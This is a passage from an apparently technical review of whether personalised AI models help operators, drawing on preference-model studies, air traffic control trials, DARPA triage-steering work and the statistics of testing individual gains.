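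Without response times, doubling the examples from 8 to 16 made almost no difference, which fits the theory. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be difficult to collect reliably, and in a control room they also depend on workload and interruptions. The theory also averages over many people with identical priorities, but an operator's priorities may not exactly match anyone else's.

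*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a method that ranks responses using only a profile of the user's past content, without labelled choices. A control room could try something similar with operators' written reports, but the reports might be better evidence of how operators write than of how they set priorities.

### A direct test of the individual terms

A model with individual settings may beat an older shared model because it is better trained, not because the settings are useful. Eldagla and colleagues separated these effects by fitting the complete model, then setting every δ_u to zero and measuring accuracy again.

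The data came from two collections of people's choices between chatbot responses. Community Alignment, a study of 15,000 people in five countries, supplied 200 English-language users who each had at least 50 usable pairs, with a median of 225. PRISM supplied 1,029 users, with a median of only 15 held-out pairs per user.

On Community Alignment, the existing reward model was right on 64% of held-out pairs and the new model on 67%. All of this improvement came from the shared direction, since the individual terms changed held-out accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. On PRISM, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted to another user.

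The researchers checked whether their settings had suppressed the individual terms. They tried nine values of λ_δ, including zero, and found no gain at any. They also found no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

They then fitted the model to 140 users and adapted it to 60 new ones.

| Pairs from each new user | Shared direction only | After adapting | Change |
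|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −0.0124 ± 0.0129 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −0.0114 ± 0.0097 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.0034 ± 0.0036 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.0053 ± 0.0034 |

Adapting from five pairs lowered accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points, roughly as much as results varied between runs. Adaptation didn't improve accuracy with any amount of data. The shared direction worked about as well for new users as for those in the training data. When the researchers split 941 users into two halves and fitted a direction to each, the first half's direction was right on 67.0% of the second half's held-out pairs, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction.

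The same data show how easily a personalised model can overfit. LoRe was right on 99.5% of the training pairs but only 61% of the test pairs, a lower score than the existing reward model's. The new method scored 72.5% on the training pairs and 67% on the test pairs. LoRe did much better with only one column, which limited how much it could memorise.

A method that finds no individual differences may be unable to detect them. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who judged the same responses by different priorities. In 37% of the distinct pairs, some users preferred one response and others the opposite. A user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's, whereas the gap was about zero in the real data.

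They also added artificial preferences to the real PRISM responses, dividing users into two groups with opposite tastes. Accuracy rose from 0.54 without the added preferences to 0.83 with them. The method can therefore find strong differences from about as much data as PRISM users supply. But the weakest preference tested was half as large as the typical distance between two responses, and real differences between people could be much subtler. Even with the artificial preferences, the method matched only about half of the users to their own direction.

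### Studies that report gains

The table compares the accuracy of shared models and models with individual settings. Reddit is the collection of summary comparisons that Shashidhar and colleagues also used. The numbers in brackets are training pairs per annotator. VRF, the method Lee and colleagues propose, estimates a person's weights and how uncertain those estimates are.

| Comparison | Data | Shared | Individual |
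|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, LoRe | Reddit (100) | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Bose and colleagues, LoRe | Reddit (150) | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| Bose and colleagues, LoRe | PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, LoRe | Reddit (100) | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, LoRe | Reddit (150) | 60.9% | 61.7% |
| Lee and colleagues, LoRe | PRISM | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, VRF | Reddit (150) | 60.9% | 62.9% |
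| Lee and colleagues, VRF | PRISM | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, VRF | Simulated users | 90.4% | 95.3% |

The largest gain on real people, LoRe's 8.5 points on PRISM, is unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's published code stored the chosen response as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner from the punctuation alone. When they corrected this, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the existing reward model. They report that LoRe's creators, in private correspondence, attributed the higher published results to this bug. Lee and colleagues also found no gain from LoRe on PRISM in their rerun.

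VRF's gain on PRISM is small, and only part of it may come from personalisation. Lee and colleagues compare VRF with a separately trained shared model, not with a version of VRF that has its individual part switched off. When they replaced VRF's uncertainty-aware training penalty with the ordinary one but kept the individual weights, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below that of the shared model. Changing the penalty therefore lowered accuracy by at least as much as the gain they report.

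However, VRF's probabilities were more reliable. On PRISM, the typical gap between the predicted probability and how often the prediction came true fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. A control-room system could use such estimates to rely on an individual model only when that model's confidence is high.

The result for simulated users is weak evidence about real people, because each simulated user is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the structure that a factored model assumes. Even so, a factored model can be less accurate than a shared one. In the same tests with very diverse simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues' method was right 81.1% of the time for new users, compared with 90.5% for the shared model.

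In their own tests, Shenfeld and colleagues found that, with fewer than ten answers from each new user, the method ranked responses 10–15% better than a shared model. The volunteers who preferred its personalised responses compared them with GPT-4o's default ones, so a better non-personalised response might have pleased them as much.

The Reddit results are probably the most relevant to operators, because the annotators did one kind of task repeatedly. The 40 annotators in the analysis by Bose and colleagues labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average. In the table, LoRe and VRF always beat the shared model on this dataset, though only by about one to two points in the tests by Lee and colleagues. VPL, an earlier personalised method, did worse than the shared model in three of the four Reddit tests that the two teams ran. In the tests by Bose and colleagues, LoRe's gain over the shared model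 fell from 5.6 points to 2.8 as the training data increased from 100 to 150 pairs per annotator. More data should have increased the gain if it came purely from learning individual tastes, so the shared model may have been short of data.

Kang, Rezk and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit from personalising. Models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the final responses people received.

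### What the null result leaves open

The experiments by Eldagla and colleagues don't show that people have the same preferences. Each person's term, δ_u, is a linear adjustment to a description that an existing reward model produces, and training never changes that description. If the description leaves out something on which people disagree, no choice of δ_u can recover it. A linear term also can't represent someone who is cautious only when two warning signs appear together, unless the description already includes that combination. The researchers used only one reward model for the descriptions, so another might have given a different result.

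The range of ±0.0019 is the variation between repeated runs. It doesn't include the variation from choosing a different 200 people.

Chatbot users also differ from trained operators in that they ask about all kinds of subjects, so a preference that appears in one conversation may be irrelevant in the next. Operators handle the same few types of incident for years, and a designer can describe the plans by the goals on which operators are likely to disagree. With one or two meaningful settings, such as the distance a controller leaves between aircraft, a few dozen judgements might be enough to personalise a model. But training and common procedures may make operators more alike than members of the public, leaving less to personalise.

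None of these studies measured how often the same person would repeat the same choice, so we can't tell whether chatbot users have few stable differences or whether inconsistent choices hide them. Some datasets can't be used to find out, such as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which contains only one query per user.

A designer can run the same test on operators' own data before deciding to use individual settings. The designer would set the individual terms to zero, exchange them between operators, and add artificial differences of a realistic size to see whether the method can find them. The test takes little computing time. Once Eldagla and colleagues had the descriptions of the responses, they fitted a model to 200 users in about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

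The harder part is collecting enough held-out choices. Suppose the control room's shared and individual models disagree on 10% of choices, and the individual model is right in 65% of those cases. Its overall accuracy is then 3 percentage points higher than the shared model's. The manager would need about 440 held-out choices, or 22 from each of the 20 operators, for a gain of that size to be two standard errors above zero.

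## What trials with air traffic controllers and triage decisions found

In 2020, van Rooijen and colleagues tested personal models on simulated air traffic control, a task much closer to an operator's work than judging text. The participants were twelve university staff and students. Some had experience only from earlier experiments, and the most experienced had completed a five-day controller course.

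Each participant guided aircraft to their exit points in four 20-minute runs, playing two traffic scenarios twice each. Each scenario had ten planned conflicts. Participants could change an aircraft's heading or speed, or send it straight to its exit point. With every command, the software saved a diagram of the speeds and headings that would keep that aircraft clear of the others. For each participant, the researchers trained three neural networks to predict the command's type, direction and size from this diagram. They used the first three runs for training and the last for testing.

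Plain accuracy can be misleading for this task. If a participant changes heading in 95 commands out of 100 and speed in the other five, a model that always predicts a heading change is 95% accurate. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which for two kinds of command is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are the numbers of heading and speed commands that the model predicts correctly, FP is the number of speed commands it predicts as heading commands, and FN is the number of heading commands it predicts as speed commands. Perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting a heading change scores 0. A model that correctly predicts 90 of the 95 heading commands and 4 of the 5 speed commands is only 94% accurate, but its coefficient is 0.57.

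The individual networks scored 0.76 on average for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type. Overall, they beat general networks by 0.08 (standard deviation 0.10, p = 0.02). If two commands were equally common and the model was equally good at predicting both, that would be a gain of four percentage points in accuracy. One participant gained 0.20 and two gained nothing, possibly because those two changed strategy in the last run.

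The participant who gained most worked differently from the others. Networks trained on that person scored 0.72 on the person's own last run but averaged only 0.37 on other people's. For five of the 12 participants, the networks did best on the participant's own data, while the networks for the rest scored about as well on anyone's.

The comparison with general networks was uneven, however, because each general network learned from a random sample of everybody's commands that was only as large as one participant's data. A shared model in a real workplace could use about twelve times as much data. In the invented control room, with two judgements per operator, a separate estimate has an error of 128, while a shared estimate based on all 40 judgements has an error of 67. If the shared estimate could use only two judgements picked at random from the whole team, its error would be about 220,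 and separate estimates would look more accurate. The study therefore shows that people solve conflicts differently, but not that separate networks would outperform one trained on everybody's data.

### Consistency and prediction

The researchers also found a correlation of 0.75 between how consistent participants were and how well their networks predicted them. With 12 people, the 95% interval is about 0.3 to 0.9.

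For the type and direction of commands, the study measures consistency as the share of times a person chose their most common command. Someone who turns aircraft right 90 times in 100 scores 0.9. This captures a person's overall habit more than whether they repeat a choice in the same situation. A participant who always turned right in one kind of conflict and always left in another could score as low as 0.5 and still be perfectly predictable. Since everyone played each scenario twice, comparing the two attempts would have been a better test.

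Some of the prediction errors came from the networks. They usually scored above 0.95 on the commands used for training but much lower on held-out ones, which is a sign of overfitting. Held-out scores could differ by more than 0.2 depending on which fifth of the training data the researchers set aside. Judging by its layer sizes, each network had about 2.8 million weights to fit to an hour of one person's commands. The diagram also showed only a single moment, whereas some participants planned several steps ahead.

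In a Delft master's thesis, *Individual Prediction Modelling for Air Traffic Control using Supervised Learning*, Kloosterman (2022) found that a revised network predicted individuals significantly better. The networks of the time therefore partly limited the 2020 scores.

### Professional controllers in Italy and Sweden

The European project MAHALO tested personalised advice on professional controllers in 2022. Westin and colleagues had too little data from these trials to train personal networks, so they built personal models by hand. Of the 34 controllers who took part, the analysis covered 18 in Italy, who averaged 21.3 years of experience, and 14 in Sweden, who averaged 16.5.

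Each controller first solved six conflicts six times each, in disguised versions. Four to six weeks later, they returned to work with a system that proposed solutions to two of those conflicts. In one, the aircraft crossed at an angle of 68 degrees, and in the other at 134 degrees. The advice came from three sources:

- the controller's hand-built personal model;
- a group model, which learned from 720 solutions for the Italian trial and from 1,296 for the Swedish one;
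- an optimised model, which ignored controllers' habits and looked for a safe solution with a small detour.

The researchers combined each source with three levels of explanation, so every controller saw each conflict nine times. After responding to the advice, controllers rated how much they agreed with it.

| Trial and conflict | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised | Personal and group |
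| Italy, 134 degrees | Depended on the explanation | Depended on the explanation |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group | Optimised |

In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers generally accepted the optimised advice as it was but adjusted the other two kinds slightly. They changed the proposed distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 nautical miles with optimised advice, 1.52 with group advice and 1.62 with personal advice. When the advice came with the least explanation, they rated the personal advice as less similar to their own way of working than the optimised advice. Either the personal models did not capture what these controllers wanted, or the controllers wanted something different six weeks later.

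Swedish controllers responded to the same conflict in nearly the opposite way. They usually accepted personal advice unchanged and responded to it faster than to group advice. In the 134-degree conflict, they also accepted group advice and mostly altered the optimised advice.

In the Italian 134-degree conflict, no type of advice did clearly better than the others. As the explanations became more detailed, controllers agreed more with the group advice and less with the personal and optimised advice.

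Part of this inconsistency probably comes from the models. Each personal model was built from only six solutions to a conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much distance they left. More than half of the Swedish group model's training data came from the Italian trial, so the model represented Swedish controllers less well than its name suggests.

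The optimised models also differed between countries. In Italy, the advice arrived about 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed for 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles between the aircraft. In Sweden, it arrived after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for about 10.5. When the Swedish controllers saw the full explanation for the 134-degree conflict, even those whose habits were closest to that target reduced the distance by a median of 1.05 nautical miles, and the others by 3.24. A smaller shared target would have suited both halves of the group better, so the result overstates the need for personal models.

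*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) turned the results into 20 guidelines. One is that controllers are more likely to accept a system that adapts to their preferences, and another is that advice shaped by the group's preferences has no added benefit. The trials support neither as a general rule, because personal advice did worse than optimised advice in one of the four cases, and group advice did about as well as personal advice in another.

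Cocchioni and colleagues' guidelines on data follow more directly from what happened. They advise designers to collect a large amount of data from each person over a long period, and to plan a simpler version of the system in case there isn't enough. They also recommend checking personalised systems against performance targets, because imitating a controller could make traffic management less efficient, and a high acceptance rate would not reveal that loss.

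### One adjustable margin

The distance a controller likes to leave between aircraft seemed to matter more than other habits. Westin and colleagues noticed that controllers' average distances tended to form two clusters, and they split each trial's participants into a half closer to the optimised model's target and a half further from it. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, the closer half accepted the fully explained advice more readily.

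This is good evidence that the margin matters, but weak evidence that there are two types of controller, because the gap between the halves was small. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, for example, controllers in the closer half had averages less than 2.3 nautical miles from the target, and those in the other half had averages more than 2.5 nautical miles from it.

The researchers suggest exploring a compromise in which the system optimises the solution but lets each controller adjust some settings. They consider the separation margin the most promising of these. This approach needs far less data than training a personal network. Partial pooling would give a controller's own average margin 90% of the weight after 36 solved conflicts, assuming the invented control room's ratio of noise to real differences.

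Controllers could also set the margin themselves, so the system would not have to infer it. The designer can keep the legal minimum separation as a hard constraint and test the system at the lowest and highest permitted settings. The trials did not include such a system, so it remains a proposal. A single margin may be too simple, since a controller might want more distance in some kinds of conflict than in others.

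### Where controllers agree enough to share a model

Personal differences may matter less for other decisions in the same job. At an air traffic control centre in Maastricht, engineers are developing a system that would take over routine flights and leave complex ones to people. In *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij (2025) studied how to decide which flights to hand over, working with professional controllers from that centre.

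In one experiment, he added a single flight to a snapshot of real traffic and asked controllers to rate how complex that flight was. Their ratings differed, but they reliably identified the most and least complex flights. He concludes that the rule for allocating flights may not need tuning to individual controllers. This fits the earlier calculation of the value of personalising, in which differences between operators almost never changed a decision when one option was clearly better. The case is less clear for flights of middling complexity, where two controllers could reasonably disagree about whether to keep the flight.

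In an earlier experiment in the dissertation, controllers were free to choose which flights to delegate, and they mostly ignored the system's suggestions. Those suggestions followed simple rules, and de Rooij attributes part of the difficulty to the allocation method. In the final experiment, controllers preferred a scheme that accounted for how flights interact over one based only on traffic flows. A better rule, shared by all controllers, therefore improved the system without any model of the individual.

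Designers of current air traffic systems don't always personalise them. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, which draws on one ranked library of strategies from expert controllers and simulates each plan before acting on it. Aircraft in its airspace follow predefined lanes, which reduce the choice from dozens of headings to a few routes and should leave less room for personal style.

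UK controllers who walked through its decisions found them consistent with expert reasoning. These checks were preliminary and used simplified scenarios. They don't show whether different controllers would rank the strategies in the same order.

### Steering triage decisions by measured attributes

Medics who triage casualties decide whom to treat first, often with too little time and equipment. DARPA (2022), the US military's research agency, launched the In the Moment programme to study algorithms for such decisions. The programme planned two phases over three and a half years, and compared algorithms given a person's decision-making attributes, which are measurable tendencies such as risk aversion, with baseline algorithms that weren't given them. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, says the programme also aims to score how well an algorithm's attributes match a person's,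 so that people have a basis for trusting it.

The dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) shows how the early systems worked. It contains 62 triage scenarios that cognitive scientists wrote around six attributes. Eight concern risk aversion, defined as a preference for actions with a narrower range of outcomes, sometimes with a somewhat worse expected result. Each scenario has answers that represent a high or a low level of an attribute.

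The researchers described the desired level of a trait, such as high risk aversion, in a language model's instructions, without retraining it. They asked the model five times with these instructions and five times with instructions for the opposite level. Each answer under the desired instructions counted as a vote for the option it chose, and each answer under the opposite instructions counted as a vote against the option it chose. For example, if four of the five answers under high risk aversion choose to wait for help, and only one of the five under low risk aversion does, waiting scores 4 − 1 = 3 and going ahead scores 1 − 4 = −3.

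With this method, Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 picked the intended answer 83.0% of the time for high targets and 86.4% for low ones, compared with about 50% for both without steering. Falcon, with 7 billion parameters, remained below 50%. That failure is specific to an early model, since Mistral's model of the same size exceeded 80%.

Not all the 2025 systems did better on the same scenarios. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) steered four general language models with instructions alone, without the voting.

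| Model | All six attributes | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65.7% | 50.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 75.3% | 87.5% |

A model that ignores its instructions gives the same answer for high and low targets, so it is right about half the time. The smallest Llama model therefore did no better on risk aversion than an unsteered one. Eight scenarios with two targets each make 16 decisions, so 87.5% means 14 right answers and 50% means 8. Because the samples are small and developers have since replaced these models, the results are little help to a designer choosing a model today.

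The labels are a more lasting problem. Each scenario's author decided which answer was risk-averse, and at least one other researcher reviewed the decision. High accuracy therefore means a model follows the researchers' definition of risk aversion, but a real risk-averse medic might choose differently.

### Separating the scores from the choice

The later systems work in two steps. Kitware, which developed several of them, explains in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that a language model first scores each option on the relevant attributes, and a separate calculation then makes the choice. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* adds that this calculation picks the option whose scores are closest to the person's profile. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the paper behind the method, tests it on public datasets that label each response with several attributes.

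In the invented control room, suppose holding traffic scores 0.9 on caution and releasing it scores 0.4. An operator whose caution is 0.68 is closer to holding (0.22 away) than to releasing (0.28 away), so the system holds. A colleague at 0.60 is closer to releasing (0.20 away) than to holding (0.30 away), so it releases. All operators share the model that produces the scores, but each has their own profile. A supervisor can read the profile, and changing it requires no retraining.

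Matching a plan's score to an operator's profile is different from weighing goals. If two plans cause the same delay and one is safer, any operator who puts some weight on safety should prefer the safer one. A matching system could still reject it as too cautious for a moderately cautious operator. To avoid this, the score has to describe how much the plan gives up for safety rather than how safe it is.

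The choice of technology may matter less than the quality of the profiles. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with an older kind of system that searches past cases for similar decisions. All three matched the target profiles about equally well, though the case-based system was slightly better for a moderate attitude to risk. However, the profiles were of three invented people with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a neural network generated the correct answers from those numbers. Real people are unlikely to follow one number so exactly.

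### Whether medics delegate to a system that decides as they do

In the Moment also tested the effect of matching on real medics. An undated presentation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, reports results for 64 military medical staff. The researchers had recruited 75, of whom 52 were combat medics. They measured four attributes:

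- how much a person favours patients who aren't to blame for the situation;
- how much they favour patients from their own unit;
- how much they protect their own safety;
- whether they look for more casualties or stay with current patients.

The researchers then showed each participant decisions by three systems. One followed the available profile closest to the participant's own, one followed the furthest, and one was a baseline with no profile. Participants rated their trust in each and chose which they would rather delegate to.

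Participants trusted a system more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation looks much larger. Participants who had to choose between the matched system and the baseline chose the matched one 85% of the time. Each one-unit increase in similarity multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.75, which would raise an even chance to 73%.

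The two results are compatible, because a small but consistent advantage can decide most head-to-head choices. The medics had to choose between two systems and couldn't keep the decision for themselves, so the 85% doesn't mean that they would delegate 85% of their decisions. Kitware blurs this distinction when it describes the programme's goal as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%. Elsewhere it describes the goal as a preference for matched systems over baseline ones, which fits what the medics did.

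The experiment also did not compare personalised systems with one tuned to the average medic, which is the comparison a designer most needs. The baseline was an unsteered system that may have made choices few medics would make, so a system tuned to the average medic might also have beaten it in most comparisons. Since participants saw the closest available profile, a few group models might work as well as a model for each person.

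*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on high-stakes decisions such as triage, links similarity to delegation in its title. A British trial, which the UK government announced in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, used DARPA's methods to examine the same link. According to Defence Leaders, researchers profiled medics with questions such as whether to treat an injured attacker before the victim, then placed them in virtual-reality scenes with mass casualties. Pathfinder International reports that the researchers didn't initially tell participants that the decisions they were judging came from AI. This kept distrust of machines from affecting their first answers. The early findings suggest only that similarity could increase confidence in delegating.

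A system that favours a medic's own unit, as the medic does, may also earn that medic's trust while treating other patients worse.

### Acceptance is not the same as a better decision

Acceptance and delegation measure whether people will use a system, not whether its decisions are right or whether people notice when they are wrong. In the MAHALO trials, more explanation tended to make controllers less favourable to the advice, although the overall effect wasn't significant. Westin and colleagues think that details about the target distance made it easier for controllers to see a mismatch with their own preferences. High acceptance of unexplained advice could therefore just mean that controllers hadn't noticed what they disagreed with.

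In the invented control room, suppose the manager gives operators 200 proposals, 20 of which contain a serious mistake.

| | Shared model | Personal models |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 140 of 180 | 165 of 180 |
| Flawed proposals accepted | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| All proposals accepted | 72% | 87.5% |

The personal models clearly do better on acceptance, but operators now let through half of the serious mistakes, up from a fifth, perhaps because the proposals look like their own work. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does and how much time operators save on the sound proposals.

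What operators say they would delegate can also differ from what they delegate during a task. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording how responsibility moves between a person and an AI system from moment to moment, including what the person inspects and when they take back control. By this standard, an operator who delegates widely but steps in promptly when something goes wrong may be supervising better than one who delegates little and checks none of it. A trial of personal models could randomly assign each incident to a shared or a personal model, then record these handovers and checks and how the incident ended.

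## Testing and supervising many models

Trials of personal models usually report an average change in accuracy. This average can hide people whose own model does worse than the shared one, or who gain nothing, like two of the 12 participants in van Rooijen and colleagues' study.

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, examined this problem in medicine, where developers often personalise models by group, such as sex and age. They trained two models to screen for sleep apnoea using data from 1,152 people, one with sex and age and one without. Including sex and age lowered the overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. In a separate test on held-out people, this kind of personalised model had an overall error rate one percentage point higher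 than the general model's.

Personalising can harm a group if the model has too few ways to adjust. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with 101 made-up patients. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have the disease, while none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A model with no personal information predicts that nobody has it and makes 50 errors. A personalised model that adds one fixed amount to a patient's predicted risk for being young and another for being female makes only 24 errors, but all 24 are for young women, whom the general model had classified correctly.

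The same could happen in the invented control room if the system used one caution setting per operator across all kinds of incident. Suppose an operator is more cautious than colleagues about fires but less cautious about stalled lorries. If most of the operator's recorded choices concern fires, the setting will go up, and the system will get worse at predicting the operator's choices about lorries.

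Training a separate model for each group avoids this restriction but leaves less data for each model. For sleep apnoea, separate models reduced the held-out error rate by 7.0 points overall. The rate fell by 21.7 points for the group that gained most and rose by 7.8 for the group that lost most.

On four of six clinical datasets, at least one group would have done significantly better with the general model or another group's predictions than with the most common kind of personalised model. This is weak evidence of how common harm is, because the tests used a 10% significance level and each dataset had four to six groups. Unless the results were corrected for testing several groups at once, chance alone would flag at least one unharmed group as harmed in 34% to 47% of datasets.

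### Three models on the same cases

The designer can test whether a personal model helps a particular operator by comparing three models on the same held-out judgements from that operator: the operator's own, the shared one and a colleague's. Suriyakumar and colleagues set two conditions for groups that apply equally well to individuals. Personalised predictions should be at least as accurate as those from a general model, and as those tailored to anyone else. Otherwise, people have a reason to withhold or misreport their personal information. An operator with a badly fitted model might similarly log in under a colleague's name.

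The table shows invented results for three operators, and assumes enough judgements to rule out chance.

| Operator | Own model | Shared model | Colleagues' models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 78% | 75% |
| B | 81% | 78% | 81% |
| C | 74% | 78% | 73% |

Operator A's model has learned something specific to A. For B, a colleague's model works as well as B's own, so the gain over the shared model probably comes from something other than B's priorities, such as a better training method. The designer should use that method to improve the shared model. Operator C should be given the shared model, which is the remedy Suriyakumar and colleagues propose for groups harmed by personalisation.

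Operators have to judge the test cases before they see any proposal, because a proposal could influence their answer. The cases should also be more recent than the training data, so that the test can show whether a model is already out of date.

### How many judgements proof takes

When two models predict the same cases, only the cases where exactly one of them is right reveal which is better. McNemar's test compares how often each model is the one that is right. If D is the share of such cases and g is the gain in accuracy, the number of judgements required is about

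n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − g²))² / g²

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size g.

| | Gain of 3 points | Gain of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Only the operator's own model is right | 9% of cases | 15% of cases |
| Only the shared model is right | 6% of cases | 5% of cases |
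| Judgements per operator | about 1,300 | about 155 |
| Judgements for 20 operators | about 26,000 | about 3,100 |
| Operators' time, at five minutes per judgement | about 2,200 hours | about 260 hours |

A gain of 3 percentage points in accuracy is realistic for the invented control room. Suppose an operator's stable view is 68, the personal model uses exactly that number, and the shared model uses 60. The two models disagree only on incidents with a cut-off between 60 and 68. If 15% of incidents fall evenly across that range, the operator's choices will match the personal model in about 60% of them and the shared model in about 40%, because the operator's judgements vary so much from day to day. The personal model is then about 3 percentage points more accurate over all incidents.

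Proving the benefit takes over 300 times as many judgements as the break-even number of four. The gap is so large because the designer calculates the break-even number from known variances, while the test doesn't use them and must detect a small gain in one person's inconsistent choices.

The designer can collect fewer judgements by asking operators only about incidents on which the two models disagree. If there are two plans to choose from, exactly one model is right on each of these incidents, so about 195 judgements would be enough for the 3-point gain and about 30 for the 10-point gain. The designer knows both predictions in advance, so finding these incidents takes no time from operators.

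Numerical answers also help. If the operator at 68 states a weight each time instead of choosing a plan, the designer can compare how far each model's number is from the operator's. About 125 answers would then give 80% power.

Proving that the team gains on average takes far fewer judgements than proving that every operator gains. For a 3-point gain, the designer needs about 1,300 judgements in total to prove the average, or 65 from each of the 20 operators. If the designer instead tested each operator separately, with 1,300 judgements from each, the tests would still miss about four of the 20 gains even if all 20 were real. To have an 80% chance of confirming all 20, the designer would need about 3,000 judgements from each operator.

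With only 65 judgements per operator, individual results are too noisy to act on alone. Suppose personal models improve accuracy by 3 points on average, and the true gains vary between operators with a standard deviation of 3 points. If an operator's own model scores 5 points below the shared one in the test, partial pooling gives an estimated true gain of about +0.7 points and roughly a 60% chance that the operator benefits. Withdrawing every personal model with a negative result would therefore remove many useful ones.

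### Limits that apply to any test

*On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every test of whether all groups gain from a personalised model, so a better statistical method can't remove the problem entirely. The paper defines the benefit of personalisation as the smallest gain in accuracy for any group. If one group loses 2 points and all the others gain 10, the benefit is −2.

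The test must distinguish between two possibilities: that at least one group loses accuracy, and that every group gains at least ε. Its probability of error is the average of its false-positive rate and its false-negative rate, so tossing a coin would score 50%. With d groups and m people in each, the researchers show that for any test there are populations for which

probability of error ≥ 1 − (1/√d) × (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2)

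Every yes-or-no attribute in the model, such as sex or HIV status, doubles the number of groups and halves the number of people in each. With data on 8 billion people and a required gain of one percentage point, the limit rises from 13% with 18 attributes to 97% with 19. For a dataset of 50,000, a common size in medicine, the recommended maximum is three attributes.

A 97% error can't be right under this definition, because a coin toss would do better. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derive a tighter limit that never exceeds 50%. For groups of equal size and predictions that are either right or wrong, it is

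probability of error ≥ ½ × (1 − √((1 + ε²)^m − 1) / (2√d))

The collapse comes slightly sooner by this formula. With 8 billion people, the minimum error is about 6% for 16 attributes and 49% for 17.

Cornelis and colleagues also turn the limit into a minimum sample size. If each of the 20 operators counts as a group, a test of whether everyone gains at least 3 points needs about 3,400 judgements per operator to bring the minimum error down to 25%. This formula covers the hardest case, in which exactly one of the two models is right every time. If exactly one is right in only 15% of cases, their more general theorem lowers the requirement to about 510. No test can work reliably with fewer judgements than that, but a given test may need more, so the figure doesn't conflict with the larger numbers for McNemar's test.

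Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that testing is unreliable when there are more groups than people per group. The rule is little use in a small team, because 21 judgements from each of 20 operators would satisfy it but be far too few to detect a gain of 3 points. They also prove a limit on how accurately the benefit can be estimated. With 12 judgements from each of the 20 operators, no method can guarantee a typical error below about 9 percentage points for the operator who gains least.

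These limits concern worst cases, and a designer who knows more about the operators can sometimes do better. But the problem also arises in practice, as data from one hospital show. Cornelis and colleagues used records of 13,337 intensive-care patients to predict who would stay longer than three days, and tested whether to add age and race to the model. Adding them reduced the error rate by 0.26 points overall but raised it by 2.16 points among the 696 younger non-white patients. With a required gain of 0.2 points, any test of whether every group benefited would have had an error probability above 40%. Cornelis and colleagues expect a hospital in this position to keep the general model.

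Requiring proof for each operator would rule out most personal models, including many that help. Partial pooling improves estimates on average from the first judgement. An organisation might therefore reasonably accept a small adjustment without individual proof if it can show that every permitted setting is safe. A personal model that is expensive or collects sensitive information needs stronger evidence. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid asking for such information when they can't detect an effect from using it.

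### What grows with the number of models

Testing for benefit is only part of the work. Suppose the invented control room updates its software monthly and checks each update on 500 simulated incidents, each with two possible plans. Each operator handles ten real incidents a week, or about 500 a year. In the middle column, all operators share one model, but each operator has their own weight on safety, between 50 and 70.

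| | One shared model | Shared model with one setting each | 20 separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
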